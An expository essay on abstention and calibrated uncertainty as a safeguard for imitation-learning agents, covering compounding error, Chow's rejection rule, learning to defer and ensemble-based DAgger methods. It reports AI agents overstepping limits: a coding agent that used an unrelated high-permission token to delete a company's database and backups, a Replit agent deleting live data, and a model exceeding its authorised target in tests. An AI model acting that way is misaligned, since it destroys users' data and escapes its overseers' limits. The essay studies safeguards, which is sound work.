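# Abstention and calibrated uncertainty as a safeguard for agents that imitate humans

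## What is an imitating agent, and why might it decline to act?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns how to act from recordings of someone else acting. A person performs a task many times, and software records each situation and what the person did in it. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in each situation. The person is called the demonstrator (some papers say expert or mentor), and the resulting agent is the imitator. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, an agent tries different actions and adjusts its behavior to a numerical reward. Much of imitation's appeal is that it needs no reward, since some skills are easy to show but hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical machines, gives the example of how firmly to grasp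 a wet cup.

The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The usual version chooses the policy π that minimises the sum of log(1/π(a|x)) over every recorded pair of situation x and action a, where π(a|x) is the probability that the policy gives to a in x. A recorded action adds almost nothing to the sum if the policy gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if that probability was near 0. The sum doesn't account for consequences, so a mistake that would wipe a disk counts the same as one that would misname a folder.

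Suppose a company trains an imitating agent on years of recordings of a careful system administrator, the person who keeps its servers running. The agent reads the same screens and types the same kinds of commands. Most of these commands are harmless or easy to reverse, but a few permanently delete data.

The argument for this agent's safety is that it does only what the administrator would do. If the administrator never deletes a database without first checking the backup, neither does the agent, and nobody has to write the rule down. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose that an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time should stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. They observe that a demonstrator might have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing a certain thing. The imitator benefits from that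 reason without having to know it. Some researchers extend the argument to claim that imitators pose no risk of human extinction. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, require only that the people the agent imitates reliably avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. An administrator who is careless about backups would not meet that requirement, and neither would an agent that imitated them accurately.

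### When the agent has to guess

The agent has only the recordings, whereas the discussion above assumes it can predict what the administrator would do. If it encounters a storage system that isn't in the recordings, its policy still assigns a probability to every command, and the agent still types one. Even an ideal statistical learner would have trouble here. Cohen and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that a learner in a novel setting has to assign non-negligible probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.

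Something close to the running example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and all its backups during a routine task. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It found an unrelated access token with far wider permissions than the task required, and used it to delete a storage volume. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and that it "should have asked you first".

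That explanation is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model asked to explain a blunder will produce a plausible account, which does not establish that its internal state carried any sign of doubt before it issued the command. Without such a sign, a rule of stopping when unsure would have made no difference.

Fortune (2025) covered a similar, earlier case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a live database. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. OpenAI now treats actions that destroy data as a specific risk in its safety documentation for the coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex.

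PocketOS got its data back within days, so the incident was not a catastrophe in the strict sense, which is harm that nobody can undo and that no later good behaviour can make up for. Whether harm can be undone also matters for theory, because most formal work on imitation assumes that the agent practises in episodes that start afresh. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has "only one car to burn". They also give the example of a sales representative emailing clients, since a relationship with a real client cannot be restarted.

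### How small errors add up

Suppose the administrator's imitator has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Most errors will do no lasting damage, but if one in a hundred destroys something permanently, the chance of such a loss is about 1% over 1,000 steps and about 63% over 100,000. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 steps below 1%, the error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000.

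Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic, because a wrong step changes what the agent sees next. If it attaches a disk in the wrong place, the next screen may be one that the careful administrator never faced, so the recordings don't show how to handle it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how deviations lead to less familiar states, where accuracy drops further, which causes more deviation. This is usually called compounding error.

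*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse an imitator can do than its demonstrator. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's at a rate of ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. The imitator's expected total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The chance that the imitator ever leaves the demonstrator's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, ε no longer limits its errors, so each of the at most T remaining steps might carry the full penalty of 1. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound. If ε is 0.1% and the task has 100 steps, the bound is 10, whereas the expected penalty would be 0.1 if each slip affected only its own step. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the largest total penalty possible, so it no longer rules out any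 outcome.

This worst-case bound is tight. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the extra cost grows with the square of T. One is a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which an error makes every later answer wrong until a second error makes them right again. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 expected mistakes instead of one.

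The harm from a mistake depends on whether anyone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues define a quantity u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator has error rate ε in the states its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most uTε. Achieving that error rate usually requires querying the demonstrator during training. When a competent person could recover in a few steps, u is a small constant, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T². Misnaming a folder has a small u, while deleting a database with no backup has a u as large as the cost scale permits.

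### When the penalty can be avoided

For over a decade the T² result stood as the standard reason to distrust behaviour cloning. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for long tasks is often avoidable, without any help from the demonstrator beyond the original recordings. Their analysis uses the logarithmic formula above and assumes realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the policies that the imitator considers. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

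8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the largest total reward that a run can yield. The number of steps does not appear. It can return through R, since a task that pays up to 1 per step has R equal to T, but then the loss grows in proportion to T and not to its square. It can also return through |Π| if the policy has separate parameters for every step. Modern neural networks share their parameters across steps, so the favourable case is the common one.

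The improvement comes from judging whole runs. Up to their first disagreement, the imitator and the demonstrator pass through identical situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is acting. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore direct evidence of how the imitator will perform alone. Ross and Bagnell's theorem remains true, but it starts from an average error per step, while training on complete runs with the logarithmic formula controls the chance of any disagreement at all, which is a stricter measure. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with tasks ranging from 50 steps up to 500 for the robot and 300 for the game, and performance did not get worse as the tasks grew longer.

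That result depends on its conditions, though. Human demonstrators vary their choices, and for such demonstrators the same paper proves that the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length. Realizability is also a strong assumption to make about a person. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that without it errors multiply as sequences get longer, and that any training objective in the style of next-token prediction has this problem. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured a strong dependence on task length in behaviour-cloning experiments, and suggests that the underlying cause is the lack of a matching policy more than a shortage of data. For robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*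 (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that types commands chooses from a discrete set, where the growth is at most polynomial.

The bound also multiplies a small probability by R, the size of the stakes. This is reassuring when the stakes are a game score. But if a single command can destroy a company's records, R has to be large enough to cover that loss, and the number of recordings needed for a given level of safety rises with R.

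The guarantee also requires the agent to work in the environment where the demonstrator made the recordings. Any difference between the situations an agent trains on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift. The agent's own errors can cause one, as above, and so can outside changes, such as the company moving its servers to a new host. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even a modest change in how the environment responds to actions makes the classical guarantees vacuous. If the new situations do not overlap with the old ones, even unlimited recordings would not help. Goel, Pei and Wang give the example of a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and meets a blizzard. An ordinary imitator attempts its normal turn and may crash, while the agent they want would pull over.

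### Where language models fit

The agents that now handle servers and code are language models, which are only partly imitators. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text that people wrote. Rohatgi and Block note that behaviour cloning generalises next-token prediction, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. The demonstrators are then all the people who wrote the text, including some careful system administrators and many people who are not. Developers may add a second round of cloning on narrower material. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) studies web-browsing agents that learn from a teacher's recorded sessions, and repeats the warning about T²ε, because the student trains on situations the teacher reached but has to act in those it reaches itself.

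Training for reward comes next, and it moves the model away from human text. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which becomes infinite if the first allows something that the second rules out. OpenAI's recipe is still broadly the same, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work as contributors. The later stages can make an agent more or less careful. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their brief when a task was difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But any care added by those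 stages does not come from imitation, so the argument about inherited care does not apply to it.

### Declining to act

An imitator can be unsure in two ways. The administrator might compress old log files half the time and move them to an archive the other half, for no particular reason. An imitator that gives each option 50% has learned all there is to learn. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the demonstrator's choices and which no amount of data removes. The imitator might also give 50% each to deleting and keeping a volume on an unfamiliar system, where the administrator would certainly keep it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more demonstrations would reduce. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but asking the administrator would help only in the second.

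An agent's probabilities can be calibrated and still not help it decide when to stop. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 90% of the actions to which it gives 90% are right. An agent that reports 99.9% at every step and is right 99.9% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same number before a ruinous command as before any other.

Under the proposed safeguard, the imitator abstains when it is unsure. Instead of choosing an action, it stops, does nothing or hands the choice to a human. An abstention is called a query if the imitator asks the demonstrator and learns from the answer. The imitator's acting rate is the share of situations in which it acts by itself. An agent with an acting rate of zero does no harm of its own but also does no work, so the proposal is of interest only if the rate can be high. At a rate of 99%, the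 administrator would answer ten questions in every 1,000 steps, and the safeguard would work only if those ten included every command that would wrongly and permanently delete data.

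## When is it better to decline than to act?

If an agent acts on 99% of steps, the safeguard depends on which 1% it hands back. C. K. Chow studied the same problem in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters, working out when a machine should refuse to name a character. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, d for refusing and 0 for a right answer. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, while refusing always carries a penalty of d. Refusing therefore has the lower penalty when 1 − p is greater than d, or equivalently when p is below 1 − d. With d at 0.2, the machine answers only if it is more than 80% sure.

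If refusing carries no penalty, the machine should refuse whenever it has any doubt. Suppose instead that refusing carries a penalty of d and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. If there are two possible answers and d is one half or more, the machine should never refuse, because even a random guess has an average penalty of no more than one half, as Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) point out in *Learning with Rejection*. The penalty for refusing can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in that form. This form suits a machine whose administrator is easier to reach at noon than at 3 a.m.

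### Mistakes of different sizes

An administrator's commands do very different amounts of damage when they are wrong. Let C(a, b) be the cost of typing command a where the administrator would have typed b, and let P(b|x) be the probability of b in situation x. The expected cost of a is then

Σ_b P(b|x) · C(a, b).

The agent finds the command with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely command, and types it only if that loss is lower than the loss from asking. Suppose the imitator assigns a 99.9% probability to deleting an old volume and 0.1% to archiving it. Suppose also that a wrong deletion has a loss of 1,000,000, a wrong archiving 50, and a question 1. The expected loss is 1,000 for deleting and about 50 for archiving, so the agent asks.

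If only one kind of mistake is possible, the agent may act when its chance of error is below the loss from asking divided by the loss from the mistake. If asking has a loss of 1 and an ordinary mistake has a loss of 50, the limit is 2%. If the mistake has a loss of 1,000,000, the limit is one in a million. An inaccuracy of 0.01 percentage points in the agent's stated probabilities is harmless at the 2% limit, since a true error chance of 2.01% adds only 0.005 to the expected loss. At the one-in-a-million limit, the same inaccuracy could mean a true chance of about one in 10,000 and an expected loss of about 100 instead of 1, so the threshold would no longer separate cases where the agent should act from cases where it should ask.

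Real calibration errors are much larger than 0.01%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured an average error of about 1.9% for an ensemble of five small image-recognition networks.

The agent doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere, because Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes. With a penalty of 0.2 for refusing, the threshold is 80%, so predictions that are 88% and 96% likely to be right are treated the same. This helps somewhat when the recordings contain plenty of cases on both sides of the threshold, but near 99.9999% there are hardly any failures to learn from. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal once the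 estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The natural equivalent here would be a stricter threshold for commands that delete data.

Somebody also has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Much of the appeal of imitation was that nobody had to write down a reward, and a table of penalties for mistakes is part of one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting such penalties for disengaging an autopilot. They prefer to fix a target error rate and let the system act as often as it can within that target. I don't think this avoids having to judge how bad mistakes are, though.

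Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that setting a target error rate and setting a penalty for abstaining lead to the same class of optimal strategies. They derived the relation between the two, so choosing a target error rate also determines the penalty.

### Trading work for accuracy

Raising the confidence threshold makes an agent act less often. If higher confidence scores tend to go with fewer errors, it also lowers the error rate among the cases where the agent does act. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve of the possible trade-offs. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on this curve for neural networks that label photographs.

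| Task | Acting rate with a 2% error target | Acting rate with a 5% error target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds), one guess | 25.8% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 59.4% | 88.5% |

These networks date from 2017, and current ones would do better. But on the harder tasks, lowering the error rate meant declining many more cases. On CIFAR-100, cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% more than halved the share of images the network could classify.

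An agent that is right on 99% of its steps could in principle act on only those steps, hand over the rest and make no errors. Rabanser and Papernot measure real systems against this ideal. If a model's overall accuracy is a, a perfect selector makes no errors when it acts on a fraction a of cases or fewer, and its accuracy is a/c when it acts on a larger fraction c. They show that a real system's shortfall is at most the sum of five terms, which account for randomness in the right answer, the limits of the model, mistakes in ranking cases by confidence, small test samples, and imperfect training or changed conditions.

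Calibration does little to reduce the ranking term. A correction that leaves the cases in the same order can't reduce the shortfall, because at any given acting rate the agent still acts on the same cases. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant, made the probabilities more accurate but barely changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most. An agent that follows Chow's rule therefore needs calibration to put the threshold in the right place and a good ranking to put the dangerous commands below it.

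*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, to identify the best possible ranking of cases. It ranks each case by how common it is among those the model gets right, divided by how common it is among those the model gets wrong. Acting only when this ratio is above a threshold gives the lowest error at every acting rate. By Bayes' rule, the ratio puts cases in the same order as their true probability of being right, so the result agrees with Chow's. The denominator would be hard to estimate for a careful agent, because it makes very few mistakes.

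### Acting with no errors at all

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) showed that, under strict conditions, an agent can act often and never be wrong when making yes-or-no choices, such as whether to delete a volume. Suppose the imitator has a finite list of candidate rules for the administrator's behaviour, and one of them is exactly right. Each recording eliminates the candidates that contradict it. The agent acts only where all the remaining candidates agree. Since the true rule is always among them, any choice they agree on is correct.

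No other method that guarantees zero errors can act more often. If it acted where two survivors disagreed, the one it went against might be the true rule. With m recordings and |F| candidates, the acting rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If there are fewer possible situations than candidates, the number of situations replaces |F|. With 1,000 candidates and a δ of 1%, a learner needs about 70,000 recordings to act 99% of the time without error. A learner that never abstains and tolerates a 1% error rate needs only about 1,150, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of |F|. Twenty yes-or-no settings in a model give about a million candidates, which raises the requirement for error-free action to about 73 million recordings. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, in the worst case, no learner can improve on this requirement by more than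 a constant factor.

With infinitely many candidates, the acting rate can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's deliberately difficult example, the cases are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. The surviving lines all give the same answer within a region whose corners are recorded points, but that region touches the arc only at its corners. A new point almost certainly lands elsewhere on the arc, so the agent abstains, however many recordings it has. If the points instead come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the same strategy's acting rate approaches 1 as recordings accumulate.

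The strategy tests for epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on whether the models that fit the evidence disagree, regardless of how confident any one of them is. It cannot handle aleatoric uncertainty. An administrator who compresses logs half the time and archives them the other half will eventually contradict every fixed rule on the list. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) allows for such noise but offers a weaker guarantee. On the cases it accepts, the agent performs as well as the best candidate available, so it would still sometimes delete the wrong volume if that candidate would.

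### Certifying an error rate

Nobody can list the candidates for a large neural network. Geifman and El-Yaniv settle for a low error rate that holds with high probability. Their procedure starts with a trained network and a set of fresh cases with known answers, which it sorts by the network's confidence. It tries a threshold, counts the errors above it, and computes the highest true error rate that is still compatible with that count. If the result exceeds the target it tries a stricter threshold, and otherwise a looser one, halving the range each time. For k errors among m accepted cases, the highest compatible rate is the b that solves

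Σ_{j=0}^{k} (m choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, shared out among the thresholds tried. In the experiments δ was 0.1%, and the error rate on further test images stayed below the computed bound every time.

When there are no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)^m = δ. For a single threshold and 95% confidence, certifying an error rate of 2% takes about 150 cases without a mistake, and certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. If the agent types 1,000 commands a day, someone would have to check more than eight years of its work and find no errors.

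Even this would certify only the average error rate over all the commands the agent accepts, whereas Chow's rule requires the chance of error for each command. If deletions make up 1% of accepted commands, an agent could get every one wrong and still meet a 2% error target. (Conformal prediction, which attaches guarantees to sets of possible answers, averages in a similar way.) Testing deletions separately would solve this but would take 3 million deletions.

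### Learning where to abstain

A threshold on confidence fails if the model is most confident where it is least reliable. In a simple example from Cortes and colleagues, a model sorts points on a line by whether they lie to the left or right of a cut-off, and its confidence grows with the distance from that cut-off. A confidence threshold would make it abstain near the cut-off and act at the far left, when it should do the opposite. Cortes and colleagues therefore train a second function, the rejector, together with the classifier. In this example, the rejector only has to learn a second cut-off.

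They compared their method with the best existing confidence-based algorithm on seven small data sets, with the penalty for abstaining set at 0.25. Their method had a significantly lower average penalty on five of them. On the skin data set, the average penalty fell from 0.158 to 0.043. On pima, their method abstained in 70% of cases and misclassified 4.3% of the rest, against 11.2% for a confidence threshold that abstained equally often. On liver, it abstained in 98% of cases and brought no improvement.

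A rejector learns from mistakes in its training data, so it can only recognise the kinds of mistake that appear there. An imitator's recordings may contain no mistake as serious as a deletion that ruins the company. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) raises a further doubt about training language models to abstain. It finds that the benefit comes largely from better answers and much less from better choices about when to abstain.

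### When the human can be wrong too

Chow's d is a flat fee, as if handing over a decision always ended well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the human's own errors into account. If all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the agent should defer in situation x when

max_y P(y|x) ≤ P(the human is right|x).

The human's time can be added to the expected loss from deferring. Suppose the administrator wrongly approves one deletion in 100,000, a wrong deletion is a loss of 1,000,000, and the time to answer a question is a loss of 1. Asking then has an expected loss of 11, with 1 for the time and 10 for the risk of a wrong approval, so the agent may act when its own chance of error is below 11 in a million. If the administrator is wrong much more often than the agent, asking has a higher expected loss than acting.

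A demonstrator's answer may be wrong even for a pure imitator, whose right action is by definition the one the demonstrator would choose. A person who answers a one-line question in the middle of the night may not say what they would have done at their own keyboard. The human may also know things the model cannot see. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this, and think the hard part is recognising such cases from the outside.

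Their training method treats deferring as an extra answer the network can give. For each example, it minimises −log q(right answer), where q is the network's probability for an answer, plus −log q(defer) if the human got that example right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the optimal rule above. In one test, the simulated human labelled 95.2% of images correctly. The joint system reached 96.3%, with the network acting on 52% of images and getting 99.2% of those right. Training the network separately and then comparing its confidence with the human's gave 95.1%, no better than the human alone.

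Part of the advantage comes from letting a model of limited capacity specialise in the cases the human finds hard. But an agent that has neglected everything its administrator is good at will be a worse safeguard than an ordinary imitator when the administrator doesn't answer. Combining two decision-makers can also produce errors that neither makes alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated human, but 0.449 when the system deferred by comparing their confidence.

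### Many decisions in a row

Recent theory has moved towards agents that keep learning as they make decisions. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to pay for an expert's answer and can correct that answer before using it. For example, a weather forecast that always runs too warm becomes useful once the agent subtracts the bias. Early on, the agent corrects answers badly, so it may judge the expert worthless and stop asking just before the answers become useful. The method therefore favours asking while an expert's value is still uncertain. Over T rounds, its total expected cost exceeds an ideal policy's by an amount that grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1), so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

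This is less reassuring when a single loss can be ruinous. A shrinking average still allows one huge loss early on, and the theorem assumes a known cap on the size of errors. It also assumes that the outcome is known after every round, but a wrongly deleted archive may go unnoticed for months. The expert may also be more dependable at some times than at others. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts who change over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts who are overloaded with requests.

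The other learning guarantees in this section assume that new cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the training or test cases. Montreuil and colleagues let each case depend on earlier ones, but they need one fixed model to describe the risks and the best corrections throughout. Since an agent's own commands affect what it sees next, a threshold tested on the administrator's recordings may be wrong once the agent is at work. Rabanser and Papernot found that the shortfall from ideal selection grew as test images differed more from the training images, with models confidently wrong on cases they should have declined.

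These rules also weigh each decision separately. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that most work on selective classification concerns predicting labels, where abstaining means giving no answer. But an agent that abstains halfway through moving a database leaves it in two places. The risks these rules permit also add up. Suppose a mistake is a million times as bad as asking a question, and an agent acts a million times, each time with a chance of that mistake just under the limit of one in a million. It has about a 63% chance of making at least one. Chow's rule permits this because the expected loss is no greater than the loss from asking a million questions. Keeping the chance of any such mistake below 1% would require a limit of about one in 100 million per command, and certifying that limit would take about 300 million commands without an error.

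## How can an agent tell that it is unsure what a human would do?

To decide when to decline to act, an agent needs a measure of how unsure it is about what the demonstrator would do. The system administrator's imitator already has one candidate, the probability its policy gives to the most likely command. If that probability is 97%, the agent could type the command, and if it is 55%, the agent could ask. Chow's rule uses this probability directly, and obtaining it requires no extra computation.

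An agent that asks for help whenever its highest probability is low will often ask needlessly. With a threshold of 90%, it would ask every night whether to compress or archive the old log files, since the administrator does each half the time. Both options are harmless, and it would learn nothing from the answers. Different commands can also have the same effect. If an agent gives 10% to each of ten ways of archiving a file, its highest probability is 10% even though it is sure what to do. Semantic entropy, a measure designed for language models, reduces this problem by sampling several outputs, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring the spread across the groups.

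A high probability is more dangerous in an unfamiliar situation, because training corrects a network's probabilities only in situations that resemble the recordings. On a storage system that the recordings don't cover, the network may assign a 99% probability to a command that the administrator would never type.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free agent acts only where all the candidate rules that fit the recordings agree. To approximate this with neural networks, a developer can train an ensemble of five or ten networks on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point, and treat them as a small sample of the candidate rules. In familiar situations, training on the same recordings makes the networks' predictions similar, but in unfamiliar ones their predictions can differ.

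Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for an even choice between two options. If the K members have policies π_1 to π_K, and π̄ is the average of those policies, then

H(π̄) = (1/K) · Σ_k H(π_k) + D,

where D is never negative and measures how much the members disagree. The average entropy of the members estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and D estimates epistemic uncertainty.

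| Situation | Predictions | Total entropy | Average within members | Disagreement D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old log files | Every member gives 50% to compressing and 50% to archiving | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar volume | Half the members are sure of deleting, half of keeping | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Shared blind spot | Every member gives 99% to deleting, wrongly | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

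The agent needs to ask about the unfamiliar volume but not the log files. Total entropy is the same for both, but the agent can use D to distinguish them. If every member makes the same mistake, the agent can't detect it from any of these numbers.

Suppose the administrator's access tokens for the test environment never reached live data. The recordings then contain many harmless deletions there, and no case where the administrator had to check a token's permissions first. Every member learns that deleting there is fine. If the agent picks up a token with far wider permissions, as the PocketOS agent did, all the members recommend the deletion. Different random starting points don't help much, because the members learn from the same recordings and usually share a network design and training method.

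If five models in an ensemble each made a certain mistake independently 1% of the time, all five would make it together once in 10 billion cases. But if one situation in 1,000 also causes all five to make it, they will agree on a wrong action about once in 1,000 cases, and expanding the ensemble to a hundred models would not lower that rate. A more cautious design, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, also depends on at least one of the models being right.

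Ensembles for robots often predict a single number, such as a steering angle, and use the variance of the members' predictions to measure uncertainty. This measure can fail badly if the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the two, which steers into the obstacle. With enough recordings, every member learns the same average, so the variance falls towards zero even though the demonstrator never takes that action.

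### Robots that learned when to ask

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes an agent that acts when its confidence in an action is high and requests a demonstration when it is low. Each demonstration is added to the training data and raises the agent's confidence in similar situations. The teacher can also correct mistakes the agent made without asking. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that this confidence measure combined the model's output with the distance to the nearest recorded situation, so a confident prediction far from all the data could still trigger a request.

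The threshold was hard to set. In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) tested the method on four tasks: balancing a pole, balancing a bicycle, fighting in a strategy game and predicting which syllables of a word carry stress. In the pole and word-stress tasks, the agent became confident too early, stopped asking and never performed as well as the expert. They tried several other ways of adjusting the threshold and found none that worked in all four tasks.

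With their own method, the agent asks about situations where five models disagree, giving priority to those it is likely to meet. It learned to balance the pole after 30 to 35 questions, whereas it needed about 100 when an expert labelled every step in order. Versions that ignored how likely a situation was did very badly on the bicycle, because the agent asked about bicycles that were already falling, when no action could prevent the crash. A safeguard has the same timing problem, since an agent that becomes unsure only after starting a harmful sequence of commands may ask too late.

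Most later methods build on DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in a 2010 paper on imitation learning. DAgger lets the imitator act, has the expert label each situation the imitator reaches with the right action, adds these labels to the training data and trains the imitator again. The imitator therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes. But the expert has to label every situation, and a partly trained imitator is in control for much of the time.

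SafeDAgger reduces both problems by training a second network to predict when the imitator will be wrong. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested it in a racing simulator. For each camera image, they computed the squared difference between the imitator's steering angle and the reference driver's. They labelled the image unsafe if this exceeded 0.0025, which it did for about 22% of the early examples. The second network learned to predict the label from the image alone, so it did not need the reference driver's answer while driving. An imitator trained only on recordings drove poorly by itself, but when the second network decided when to hand over to the reference driver, it completed its laps on the three test tracks without a crash. The reference driver was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic.

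These are good results for a simple method, but they have limits. The reference driver was a program with exact data on the position of every car, so the test doesn't show how well a person would cope with sudden handovers. An imitator that failed to brake would still count as safe, because the error measure covered steering but not braking. The second network took its input from a late layer of the first, so it could not detect anything that the first network's features left out. Like the trained rejector of Cortes and colleagues, it also needs examples of the errors it must predict.

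Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added an ensemble. In the notation of *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method that builds on theirs, the imitator may act if

|a − ā| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max,

where a is the expert's action, ā the average of the ensemble's actions and σ their standard deviation. The condition on a requires the expert's answer, so it can protect a robot during training but can't tell an unsupervised agent when to stop. Only the condition on σ, which Menda and colleagues call the doubt rule, can do that.

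An experiment on a simulated pendulum compared the two conditions, using an ensemble of ten networks. The doubt rule let the imitator act only near situations in the training data. Comparing actions let it act in scattered regions, often dangerous ones, where its output matched the expert's by chance. The doubt rule also did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where it trained a better imitator for the same loss in the joint score of imitator and expert. HalfCheetah has no real accidents, so this test used the joint score as a proxy for safety.

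The method assumes that the expert usually has one preferred action, which excludes the driver who passes on either side. It also assumes that experts avoid danger, so that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption fails when the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. For example, if an administrator deletes live volumes every week, deletions would be among the most familiar commands in the recordings, so the agent's doubt would be low where a mistake does the most damage.

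Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019), in *HG-DAgger*, put the decision back in human hands. People steer worse when control keeps switching between them and a machine, partly because the car no longer responds as they expect. In HG-DAgger a human driver watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps control until it is safe again. The system records the ensemble's doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. (Confidence-based autonomy had used three times the average distance between neighbouring data points, which Kelly and colleagues consider ad hoc.)

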